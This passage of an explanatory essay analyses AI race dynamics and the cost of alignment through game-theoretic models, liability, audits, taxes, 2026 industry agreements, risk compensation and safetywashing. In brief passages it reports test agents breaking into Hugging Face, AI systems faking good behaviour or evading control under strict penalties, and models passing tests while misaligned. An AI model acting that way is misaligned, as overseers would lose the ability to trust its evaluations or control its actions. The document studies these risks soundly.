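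The results are less certain than theorems because the equations were too hard to solve in general. Jensen and colleagues instead had a computer solve them for many sets of values and kept the claims that held each time. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the three, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. The discount rewards safety itself, so a rival can't get it by racing harder.

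### How many racers, and what they know of one another

The effect of the number of competitors is clearer in an older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. Only its AI can cause a disaster, and it does so with probability 1 − s.

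The teams also mind losing to a rival. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is their enmity, the same for every team. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which of them succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, in which case it bears an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

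se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

When this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity reduces safety, while a larger μ increases it because skill then matters more than recklessness.

What the teams know about one another matters too. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
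|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capability is dangerous here because a team can use it to judge when cutting corners on safety will help it win. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival lowers its safety just enough to stay ahead. Halving the enmity between five teams that don't know anyone's capability, however, cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

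There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks. Jensen and colleagues also cite later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who found that publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a very fierce race that a team can almost certainly win by cutting corners. Armstrong's result is therefore a better argument for limiting what auditors publish than for opposing audits in general. Auditors could publish what they learn about a company's safety without revealing how close it is to its next breakthrough.

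### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate the value of acting alone. In the paper's scenario, three laboratories are in the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each spends half its computing on making AI more capable. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. A slower laboratory has more time to learn about safety before its systems become dangerous.

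A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. The smallest reduction it will accept, measured in cumulative hazard, is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount on later income, κ measures how much finishing earlier improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values, this comes to 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the pace for all three laboratories, a month's delay would be worthwhile whenever it removed at least 0.25% of risk, because no laboratory would fall behind its rivals and the rule would reflect the danger to all of them.

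One laboratory that slows down by itself achieves roughly a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to everybody:

| Computing the careful laboratory spends on research | Rivals' response | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance if all three do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

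The rivals in this example also slow down a little. But a careful laboratory can't count on their help, because they hardly respond near the starting point and would speed up if the prize were smaller. Still, a cut from 75% to 57% would be a very large benefit, and acting alone looks futile only when compared with a common rule.

The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries 25%, and the best common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%. More importantly, Gan chose κ so that the laboratories would spend half their computing on research. The model therefore can't be used to test whether real companies race that hard. The best common rule is also extreme, since it would stretch the 18 months to 69. If the rule could delay AI by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

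Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about acting alone. Suppose success is worth 100 to whichever of two developers deploys first, and deployment has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each loses 1,000. A developer that deploys expects 80 − 200 = −120. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −200, so it deploys despite expecting a loss. If each would lose 10,000 instead, the figures are −1,920 and −2,000, and deploying is still better by 80. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice because a developer's expected loss from it is the same whichever of them deploys.

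This result depends on the rival deploying anyway, with the same risk. If waiting would persuade the rival to wait as well, or if a later system would be safer, the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison, and its size matters a great deal. Tan contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which developers choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can hold if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before developers believe their rivals have committed to racing.

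### What makes cooperation likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the conditions for such an agreement while all three worked at OpenAI. Two companies each choose whether to develop AI responsibly. Let a be a company's payoff if both do, b its payoff if it alone does, c its payoff if only the other does, and d its payoff if neither does. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when:

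pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Suppose a = 8, b = −4, c = 10 and d = 2. Both companies are better off if both cooperate (8 each) than if both cut corners (2 each), but each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. If a regulator imposes a fine of 4 for cutting corners, c falls to 6 and d to −2. Each company then does better by cooperating if p, the probability that its rival cooperates, is above one half, so companies will cooperate only if they trust each other. With a fine of more than 6, cooperating is better even for a company certain that its rival will cut corners.

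The inequality contains all five factors that Askell and colleagues identify. Companies cooperate more readily when they trust each other (p), gain a lot from mutual cooperation (a), lose little by cooperating alone (b), gain little by exploiting the other (c), and suffer badly if everybody cuts corners (d). Close competition makes cooperation harder because a small sacrifice of safety may be enough to take the lead. Repeated dealings make it easier because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. If AI advances in one sudden leap, though, there may be no chance to retaliate.

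Markets already supply some of these incentives, as customers avoid products with a bad reputation. But customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and much of the harm may fall on other people. Where market incentives are too weak, industries have sometimes regulated themselves. The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice, and the chemical industry set up the Responsible Care programme. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, probably in part because a government regulator can monitor it and punish offenders, a threat that chemical companies didn't face.

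### Liability, audits and licences

Liability reduces what a company gains by cutting corners. In Tan's example, a developer that had to pay 400 for causing a catastrophe would have an expected bill of 80, which cancels its advantage from going first. But if the developer owns 200, the threat removes only half of that advantage. Tan calculates that liability in the full model must equal both developers' combined losses, which no company could pay after a global catastrophe. Tan argues that the threat could still deter developers, who don't know beforehand whether a failure would be global or small enough for a court to punish. That is plausible for a company that expects small failures to be common, but much less plausible for one that expects either success or ruin.

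Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If each developer received 50 whichever of them succeeded, neither would gain by going first. A company could promise this in a windfall clause, a commitment to give away part of any extraordinary profit. Its rivals would have to believe the promise, and the company would have to make it while it still thought it might lose.

Audits can build trust and discover faults, but they don't by themselves remove the reward for speed. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond to the lower danger by raising the share they devote to research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

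Strict penalties also depend on accurate audits. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that compete for computing resources, some of which spend part of theirs on helping people. Only the helpful systems give up resources, but their competitors also benefit from a more prosperous human population. People can correct this by restricting the unhelpful systems, but they sometimes misidentify them. Weak penalties then change nothing, and very strong ones make faking good behaviour or evading control more advantageous than behaving well. The model concerns selection among AI systems, but a company that faces ruin if it fails an imperfect test has a similar reason to prepare for the test instead of fixing the fault.

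A licence goes further than an audit because it makes releasing an unapproved system illegal. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) suggest requiring one for artificial general intelligence, with penalties that could include prison and a minimum standard of alignment that could rise with the power of the model. They warn that large companies could shape the rules to suit themselves, since start-ups would have to meet the same requirements.

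### A charge on misalignment

A charge would leave developers free to release what they like but make them pay for the harm. In the earlier market with a hundred buyers, for example, a charge of more than 15 on each unaligned system would make the aligned one cheaper for everyone. Konya and colleagues propose the formula:

T = R × M

The charge, T, is the AI system's revenue, R, multiplied by its misalignment, M, which ranges from 0 (perfectly aligned) to 1 (completely misaligned). A system with $20 billion of revenue and a misalignment of 0.10 would owe $2 billion. Reducing M to 0.05 would save its developer $1 billion, so the developer would pay for any alignment work that achieved this for less. Its competitors would face the same calculation, so even developers that didn't care about the future would have a financial reason to do alignment work.

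Revenue is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested and had no customers, so a charge on their revenue would have been zero. A developer that gave away a dangerous model would also owe nothing on it, while a popular translation service could owe a great deal for small faults that threaten nobody.

M is much harder to measure. Konya and colleagues would ask a representative sample of humanity to vote on statements about the future they want, use AI to predict the votes that people haven't cast, and compare the result with the system's likely effects. Every step is open to dispute, including how to predict what an AI system will do to the world and how to combine the wishes of people who disagree. M would also measure alignment with humanity as a whole, whereas intent alignment concerns what a system's operator wants.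 A system that faithfully served a criminal would therefore score well on intent alignment and badly on M.

If the system with $20 billion of revenue had a true misalignment of 0.20 but behaved well enough in tests to score 0.02, its developer would owe $400 million instead of $4 billion. The developer would then have a reason to spend up to $3.6 billion on making the system look aligned. Konya and colleagues doubt that the formula makes sense for superintelligent systems, because the harm could be unlimited while revenue is limited.

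Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list measurement among the main difficulties of any tax on AI, along with the risk that the taxed activity moves elsewhere and the cost to innovation. They also note that a tax can fund regulators as well as discourage harm. That may be the best argument for a crude tax. A small tax on the computing used for the largest training runs would not measure alignment, but computing is far easier to measure, and the income could pay for the tests that a better tax would need.

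### The attempts of 2026

Developers and governments tried several times to cooperate in 2026, but hardly any of these attempts required anyone to slow down. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed was only a request to the US government, so endorsing it did not oblige a company to slow down before the government acted.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on its pace, and that countries cooperate. It also committed Anthropic to doing the first without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would match that commitment, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's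 own decision to delay a model over safety concerns.

Evaluators inside a company can help its rivals trust it, which cooperation requires. Of the three proposals, admitting evaluators is also the smallest sacrifice for a company acting alone, because it can do so without giving up its lead. But both companies' promises were voluntary, and earlier in the year Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause. The larger sacrifice in the proposal, a slower pace, depended on competitors that had not agreed to it.

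The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

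The accord covers more companies than Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises do, and outside auditors could find faults that a company would rather not look for. But it carries no penalties, sets no limit on speed and doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Such a law would still let each company go as fast as it liked, which is why Gan, writing in November, expected the accord to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

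The US announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. The two countries committed only to talk. That might still matter, because they can't discuss limits on AI or check compliance without such a channel, and an American company's strongest excuse for not slowing down is that a Chinese company would overtake it.

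### The case against agreements

Any agreement to slow down creates an incentive to break it secretly. In Gan's model, three evenly matched laboratories each have a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, but one that secretly gained a year on the other two would raise its chance to 55%. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are being used for, and a discovery that makes training more efficient may be undetectable from outside the company. Tan expects inspections to slow the race during development but to become less reliable near the end, when a final burst of work could win the whole prize.

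Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it exists to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less. Customers benefit when companies race to offer better products, and an agreement to delay those products could be a cartel presented as a safety measure. American authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, so Gan thinks a safety standard is easier to defend than an agreement on prices or output. The law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the regular meetings under the accord may raise antitrust concerns. A government that sets the pace by law would largely avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't be making the agreement.

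The rule may protect the companies that are already ahead, whoever sets it. Suppose all developers have to limit research to 10% of their computing. A company with a hundred times as many chips as a newcomer can still use a hundred times as many for research. If research speeds up with the square root of computing, as Gan assumes, the larger company advances ten times as fast, and the newcomer can no longer make up the difference by devoting a larger share of its chips to research. Licences and audits also have fixed costs that weigh more heavily on small companies. In the models, fewer competitors usually means less danger, so protecting the leaders might improve safety. But it would also give a few companies more power over everybody else, a harm the models leave out.

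Finally, a national rule doesn't apply to developers abroad. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the total risk 18.5%. A rule that cuts the risk to 1% for three of them brings the total down to 7.8%, even if the fourth is abroad and stays at 5%. But if the fourth uses their delay to win their customers and hurries so much that its own risk rises to 15%, the total is 17.5% and the rule has achieved almost nothing. A country considering such a rule therefore needs to know whether the foreign developer is already going as fast as it can. If so, the rule gives that developer little reason to become more reckless, and most of the benefit remains.

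## Whether the strategies help or hinder one another

If three of four developers obey a rule and the fourth is abroad, most of the remaining danger comes from the fourth. The value of each strategy therefore depends on how many developers must pay the alignment tax for everyone to be safe. To compare the strategies, we can assume a developer aligns its system whenever the tax is no more than it is willing to pay.

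### Four developers and a 30% tax

Suppose each of four developers is equally likely to have any willingness to pay between 0 and 50%, independently of the others, and the tax is 30%. Each developer then pays with probability 20/50 = 0.4, and all four pay with probability 0.4⁴, or about 0.026. The table shows how this changes if research lowers the tax, persuasion raises everyone's willingness by ten points, or a new chief executive makes one developer certain to pay.

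| Change | Chance that the chosen developer pays | Chance that all four pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.026 |
| Tax falls to 20% | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Everyone's willingness rises by ten points | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| The chosen developer is certain to pay | 1 | 0.064 |
| The chosen developer is certain to pay and the tax falls to 20% | 1 | 0.22 |

If the chosen developer is so far ahead that only its system matters, appointing a chief executive who will pay the tax is enough, and lowering the tax adds nothing. But if any of the four developers could cause a catastrophe, safety depends on the least careful of them, and the appointment alone barely helps. In that case, appointments and research to lower the tax make each other more valuable: cutting the tax raises the chance that all four pay by about 10 percentage points, or by 15 if one of them is already certain to pay.

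*Ten people on the inside*, a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, makes a similar distinction. In his "irresponsible leader" scenario, one careless company is clearly ahead. In "some irresponsible equals", many companies deploy powerful AI at once, and he thinks at least some of them will very likely be careless.

When everyone has to pay the tax, early progress achieves little. The first careful appointment adds about 4 points to the chance that all four pay, the second 10, the third 24 and the fourth 60. Similarly, cutting the tax from 30% to 20% adds 10 points, and cutting it further to 10% adds another 28. A funder who stopped after the first disappointing result would miss most of the benefit.

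Real developers aren't independent, because they share customers, governments and news. If all four had the same willingness to pay, the probability that they all pay would be 0.4 before any strategy was applied. A lower tax or successful persuasion would raise this to 0.6, but making one developer certain to pay would leave it at 0.4, since the other three would still pay or refuse together. The appointment would help only if the others followed the new chief executive's example. They might instead refuse to pay, because a developer gains more customers by skipping alignment when its rivals are paying for it. Jensen and colleagues point to a similar incentive to move money from safety to performance in the hope of being first.

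### Cheaper safety and riskier systems

The illustration also assumes that a lower tax changes nothing except who pays. But a developer with a cheaper way of making AI safe may use it to release more dangerous systems. Economists call this risk compensation. In the classic example, Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, a post by the economist Philip Trammell, the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR stock-car racing, but many studies in other fields have found little or none.

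Trammell thinks the difference depends largely on how much people are holding back. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is much more likely to win, so a safer car is a reason to speed up, but an airline pilot has little to gain from flying recklessly, no matter how safe the plane is.

His model has one developer and no rivals. Other people do an amount of safety work, S, and the developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), and the developer maximises:

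e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

C is measured by its benefit to the developer, and k is how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe. If S is greater than k, the best choice is C = S − k, which makes the chance of survival:

e^(−(1 − k/S))

If k is 0, the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work other people do, because the developer doubles capability when safety work doubles. If k is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, extra safety work makes survival less likely. The table uses k = 1 and compares a developer that can increase capability without limit with one that can't go above 3.

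| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Aviation is like the case with a limit. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight, because passengers had little to gain from more dangerous flying.

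In AI, the limit could be a law that caps capability. Raising S from 4 to 10 lowers the chance of survival from 47% to 41% without the limit but raises it to 74% with the limit. Such a law would therefore make technical work more valuable by stopping developers from using the extra safety to build more powerful systems.

Trammell doesn't claim to know how large the effect is in AI, and he expects risk compensation usually to be only partial. Developers take time to respond, and everyone is safer in the meantime. A commenter on his post objected that AI companies weren't holding back much for safety, so making AI safer wouldn't lead them to take more risks. Trammell largely agreed, but thought there was a good chance this would change.

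In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI had had an inexpensive remedy for the model's fault, it would probably have released the model. That would have been good if the remedy had worked. But if the remedy had only removed the failures that OpenAI's tests could detect, OpenAI would have put a more capable model with a hidden fault on the market.

Overconfidence makes the problem worse. If S is 4 but the developer believes it is 8, the developer chooses a capability of 7 instead of 3, and the chance of survival falls from 47% to 17%. Trammell therefore also recommends telling decision-makers about risks they have underestimated, for example by testing their models.

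When AI becomes easier to make safe, competition can add to the pressure to take more risks. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a hypothetical breakthrough that aligns many AI systems at little cost and that researchers share with every company and government. Everyone could then build safer systems, but they could also race to build more powerful ones. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* summarises the underlying research as showing that risk compensation can be worrying even without competition, and that competition often increases it. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) gives the usual explanation that actors rush to deploy when they know a competitor may otherwise gain the benefits of being first.

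Technical researchers can reduce the danger by choosing which systems to make safer. Other things being equal, Trammell favours work on a moderately capable system that a developer would release anyway, as long as that work doesn't also make it much safer to release a more powerful system that the developer is holding back. He acknowledges a reason to work on the most powerful systems instead. Fewer people may be working on them, so an outsider's work is less likely to replace work the developer would have done itself.

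### The dispute over RLHF

Safety research can also speed up AI development by making AI more capable or profitable. The best-known dispute about this is over RLHF, which Christiano helped develop. In 2023 he argued that the technique made little difference to companies' income at the time, partly because they could get similar results by training models on examples of good answers.

One reader of Christiano's 2023 post on RLHF found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT. The reader thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The reader attributed most of this effect to RLHF.

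The $10 billion is only a guess, and ChatGPT had other advantages. It was free and anyone could use it in a browser, whereas OpenAI had offered InstructGPT to software developers for most of 2022 and caused far less excitement. But a free chatbot that ignored its users' instructions would hardly have caused a race either, so RLHF was probably a substantial part of the cause.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI company Conjecture, disputes a broader argument that advancing capabilities does little harm if somebody else would soon do the same work. It also rejects the idea that researchers should get as much capability as possible out of existing systems so that nobody is surprised later. Conjecture thinks both arguments greatly understate the harm, and that a merely plausible case isn't enough to justify speeding up AI.

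If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, the alignment researchers who developed it can't have sped up AI by much, but they can't take much credit for its safety benefits either. Their best defence is how they used the extra time. If they had RLHF a year before industry would have invented it, they gained a year to study its faults, but the commercial race may have begun up to a year early. That was a good trade if a year of research on weak models was worth more than a year's delay before dangerous ones, but nobody has measured either.

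The dispute shows that alignment methods with a negative tax have a drawback, because the money they make also pays for more capable AI. A filter that costs 1% and attracts no customers does much less to speed up AI, but someone has to be willing to pay for it.

### Safetywashing

Developers can also present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ability tests into one capability score, then checked how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and −100% opposite ones.

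Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms, and 81% for TruthfulQA. A developer could improve its score on either by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. On other tests, more capable models scored worse. They were more sycophantic (−67%) and knew more that could help someone make a biological weapon (−88%). Resistance to jailbreaks also correlated negatively with capability, but more weakly.

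These results suggest where the alignment tax is likely to matter. Some safety properties improve without extra work as models become more capable, and Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. But a correlation across models doesn't measure the tax, since sycophancy might increase with capability and removing it might still impose only a small one.

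Later studies support the warning but make the division between the two kinds of test less clear. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. The share of tests that track capability may therefore depend heavily on which ones researchers include. In 2024, Ren and colleagues had criticised Google DeepMind for treating accuracy on part of a bias test called BBQ as a measure of safety. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy had more in common with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it was still often the only bias result that developers reported when releasing commercial models.

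Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and decides which are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. The link with capability also depended on the measure. Across 20 models, general knowledge correlated at 0.71 with accuracy on all records, but at only 0.16 with accuracy on the safe ones. In an early sample of nine models, the correlation for safe records had been 0.85. Wang and colleagues call their work exploratory, and their models date from 2024 and 2025, but the drop from 0.85 to 0.16 is a good reason to distrust correlations from so few models.

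None of this makes safety research redundant. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety-specific training reduced their vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would have predicted. No gain in general ability would make a model safe from misuse, either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2 because it is capable enough to help design a weapon.

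Safetywashing also undermines efforts to make developers accept the alignment tax. Suppose a law requires a minimum score on a safety test, but scores on that test rise with capability. A developer could pass by building its next model as planned, without giving anything up for safety. Buyers would believe they were paying for alignment, and the government might conclude that no more rules were needed.

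### How careful leaders and cheaper methods can help each other

A careful leader can spend a company's money on research that lowers the tax for everyone. In the illustration, if one of the four developers is certain to pay the tax, the chance that all four pay it rises to 0.064. If that developer's research also cuts the tax to 20% for its rivals, the chance rises to 0.22, so most of the benefit comes from the research it shares.

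However, the research helps only if the rivals use it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that cautious laboratories will adopt more outside safety work than reckless ones unless a strong advocacy and policy movement accompanies that work. A new method that cuts the tax from 30% to 20% changes the decision only of developers who would pay 20% but not 30%. If those developers never adopt the method, the chance that all four pay the tax doesn't change. Advocacy for adoption may therefore do more good than another improvement to the method.

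Lowering the tax can in turn help advocates, because a legislator can more easily require a method that already works and carries a 1% tax than one nobody has invented. Even an 11% chance of passing a law that makes all four developers pay the tax would raise the chance that all four pay about as much as cutting the tax from 30% to 20%. If that cut also raised the law's chance of passing to 20%, the chance that all four pay would reach 30%.

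The same research can weaken the case for a law. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, as saying that policy will depend partly on how tractable alignment research looks. Promising results could persuade a government that developers can meet strict rules, or that it doesn't need such rules. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* concedes that good plans might become an excuse to go ahead at full speed, which would be disastrous if the plans failed, but still favours being open about them. Researchers can limit the danger by publishing a method's failures as prominently as its low tax.

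### Plans for different levels of political will

Shlegeris describes four levels of commitment that an AI developer might have. At the highest level, the developer is so cautious that AI would pose very little risk if every developer did the same. At the second, the developer is reasonable but in too much of a hurry to take precautions carefully. At the third, it is also in a hurry, but it is incompetent at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. At the lowest, it is fighting a war for survival and fears defeat as much as an AI takeover.

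Even a developer that fully accepts the alignment tax needs to know which safety measures to spend its resources on. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* describes a hypothetical developer called Magma, whose only aim is to minimise the risk of a takeover by AI or by people. The plan suggests how Magma could divide its limited resources between different goals over time, and allows for the possibility that Magma may have to do dangerous things. Shlegeris worries that too much planning assumes a responsible developer with a large lead, because competition makes that level of caution unlikely.

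Plans that need several things to go right are also fragile. If a plan has four independent requirements and each has a 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is 24%. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* therefore recommends preparing for several possible futures, as Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher do in a report on four scenarios. They prefer the "Off Switch and Halt" strategy, which, according to the post, depends on the fewest conditions.

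*Ten people on the inside* describes a much less hopeful scenario, in which ten employees are seriously worried about misaligned AI and the rest of the company only claims to be. The ten can do alignment research and gather evidence that might make the company willing to do more. But they have little influence, and the company will abandon anything that makes other employees' work harder. Only methods with a very low tax are useful in this situation, so technical work has to come first.

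Shlegeris imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing. Commenters thought this far too generous, and one suggested 0.3%, because the company would expect more profit from its other researchers. The same commenter thought almost anything useful the ten did would disrupt other people's work. If the company spent $10 billion on computing, even 0.3% would be $30 million, or $3 million for each of the ten, which is more than most donors could give. A person who is hard to replace in such a team may therefore achieve more there than by earning money to donate.

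Donors can pay for work that the ten can't do. Shlegeris expects many more people worried about extinction to be outside the careless company than inside it, and he wants the outsiders to prepare research that the ten can use. If the careless company is ahead, he suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize this research over reducing the risk from their own AI. If it is level with several others, its careful employees should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe there, because other companies can do the research that benefits everyone.

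A donor can buy research more easily than influence over a company, since donating doesn't give them a seat on its board. Money for persuasion is most useful when a law or agreement is achievable, because a successful campaign can change what all developers do at once. Before then, some of that money might do more good if it funds research to produce the evidence a later campaign will need.

The next careful person should often join the developer that has the fewest careful people. Shlegeris says he usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though this depends on their skills. He thinks one more person adds much less at Anthropic, where many people will already try to put reasonable safety measures in place, although it may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use. In the illustration, suppose that careful people leave three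 of the developers to join the fourth. The fourth becomes certain to pay the tax, but the chance that each of the others pays falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The chance that all four pay is then 0.3³, or 0.027, almost the same as before.
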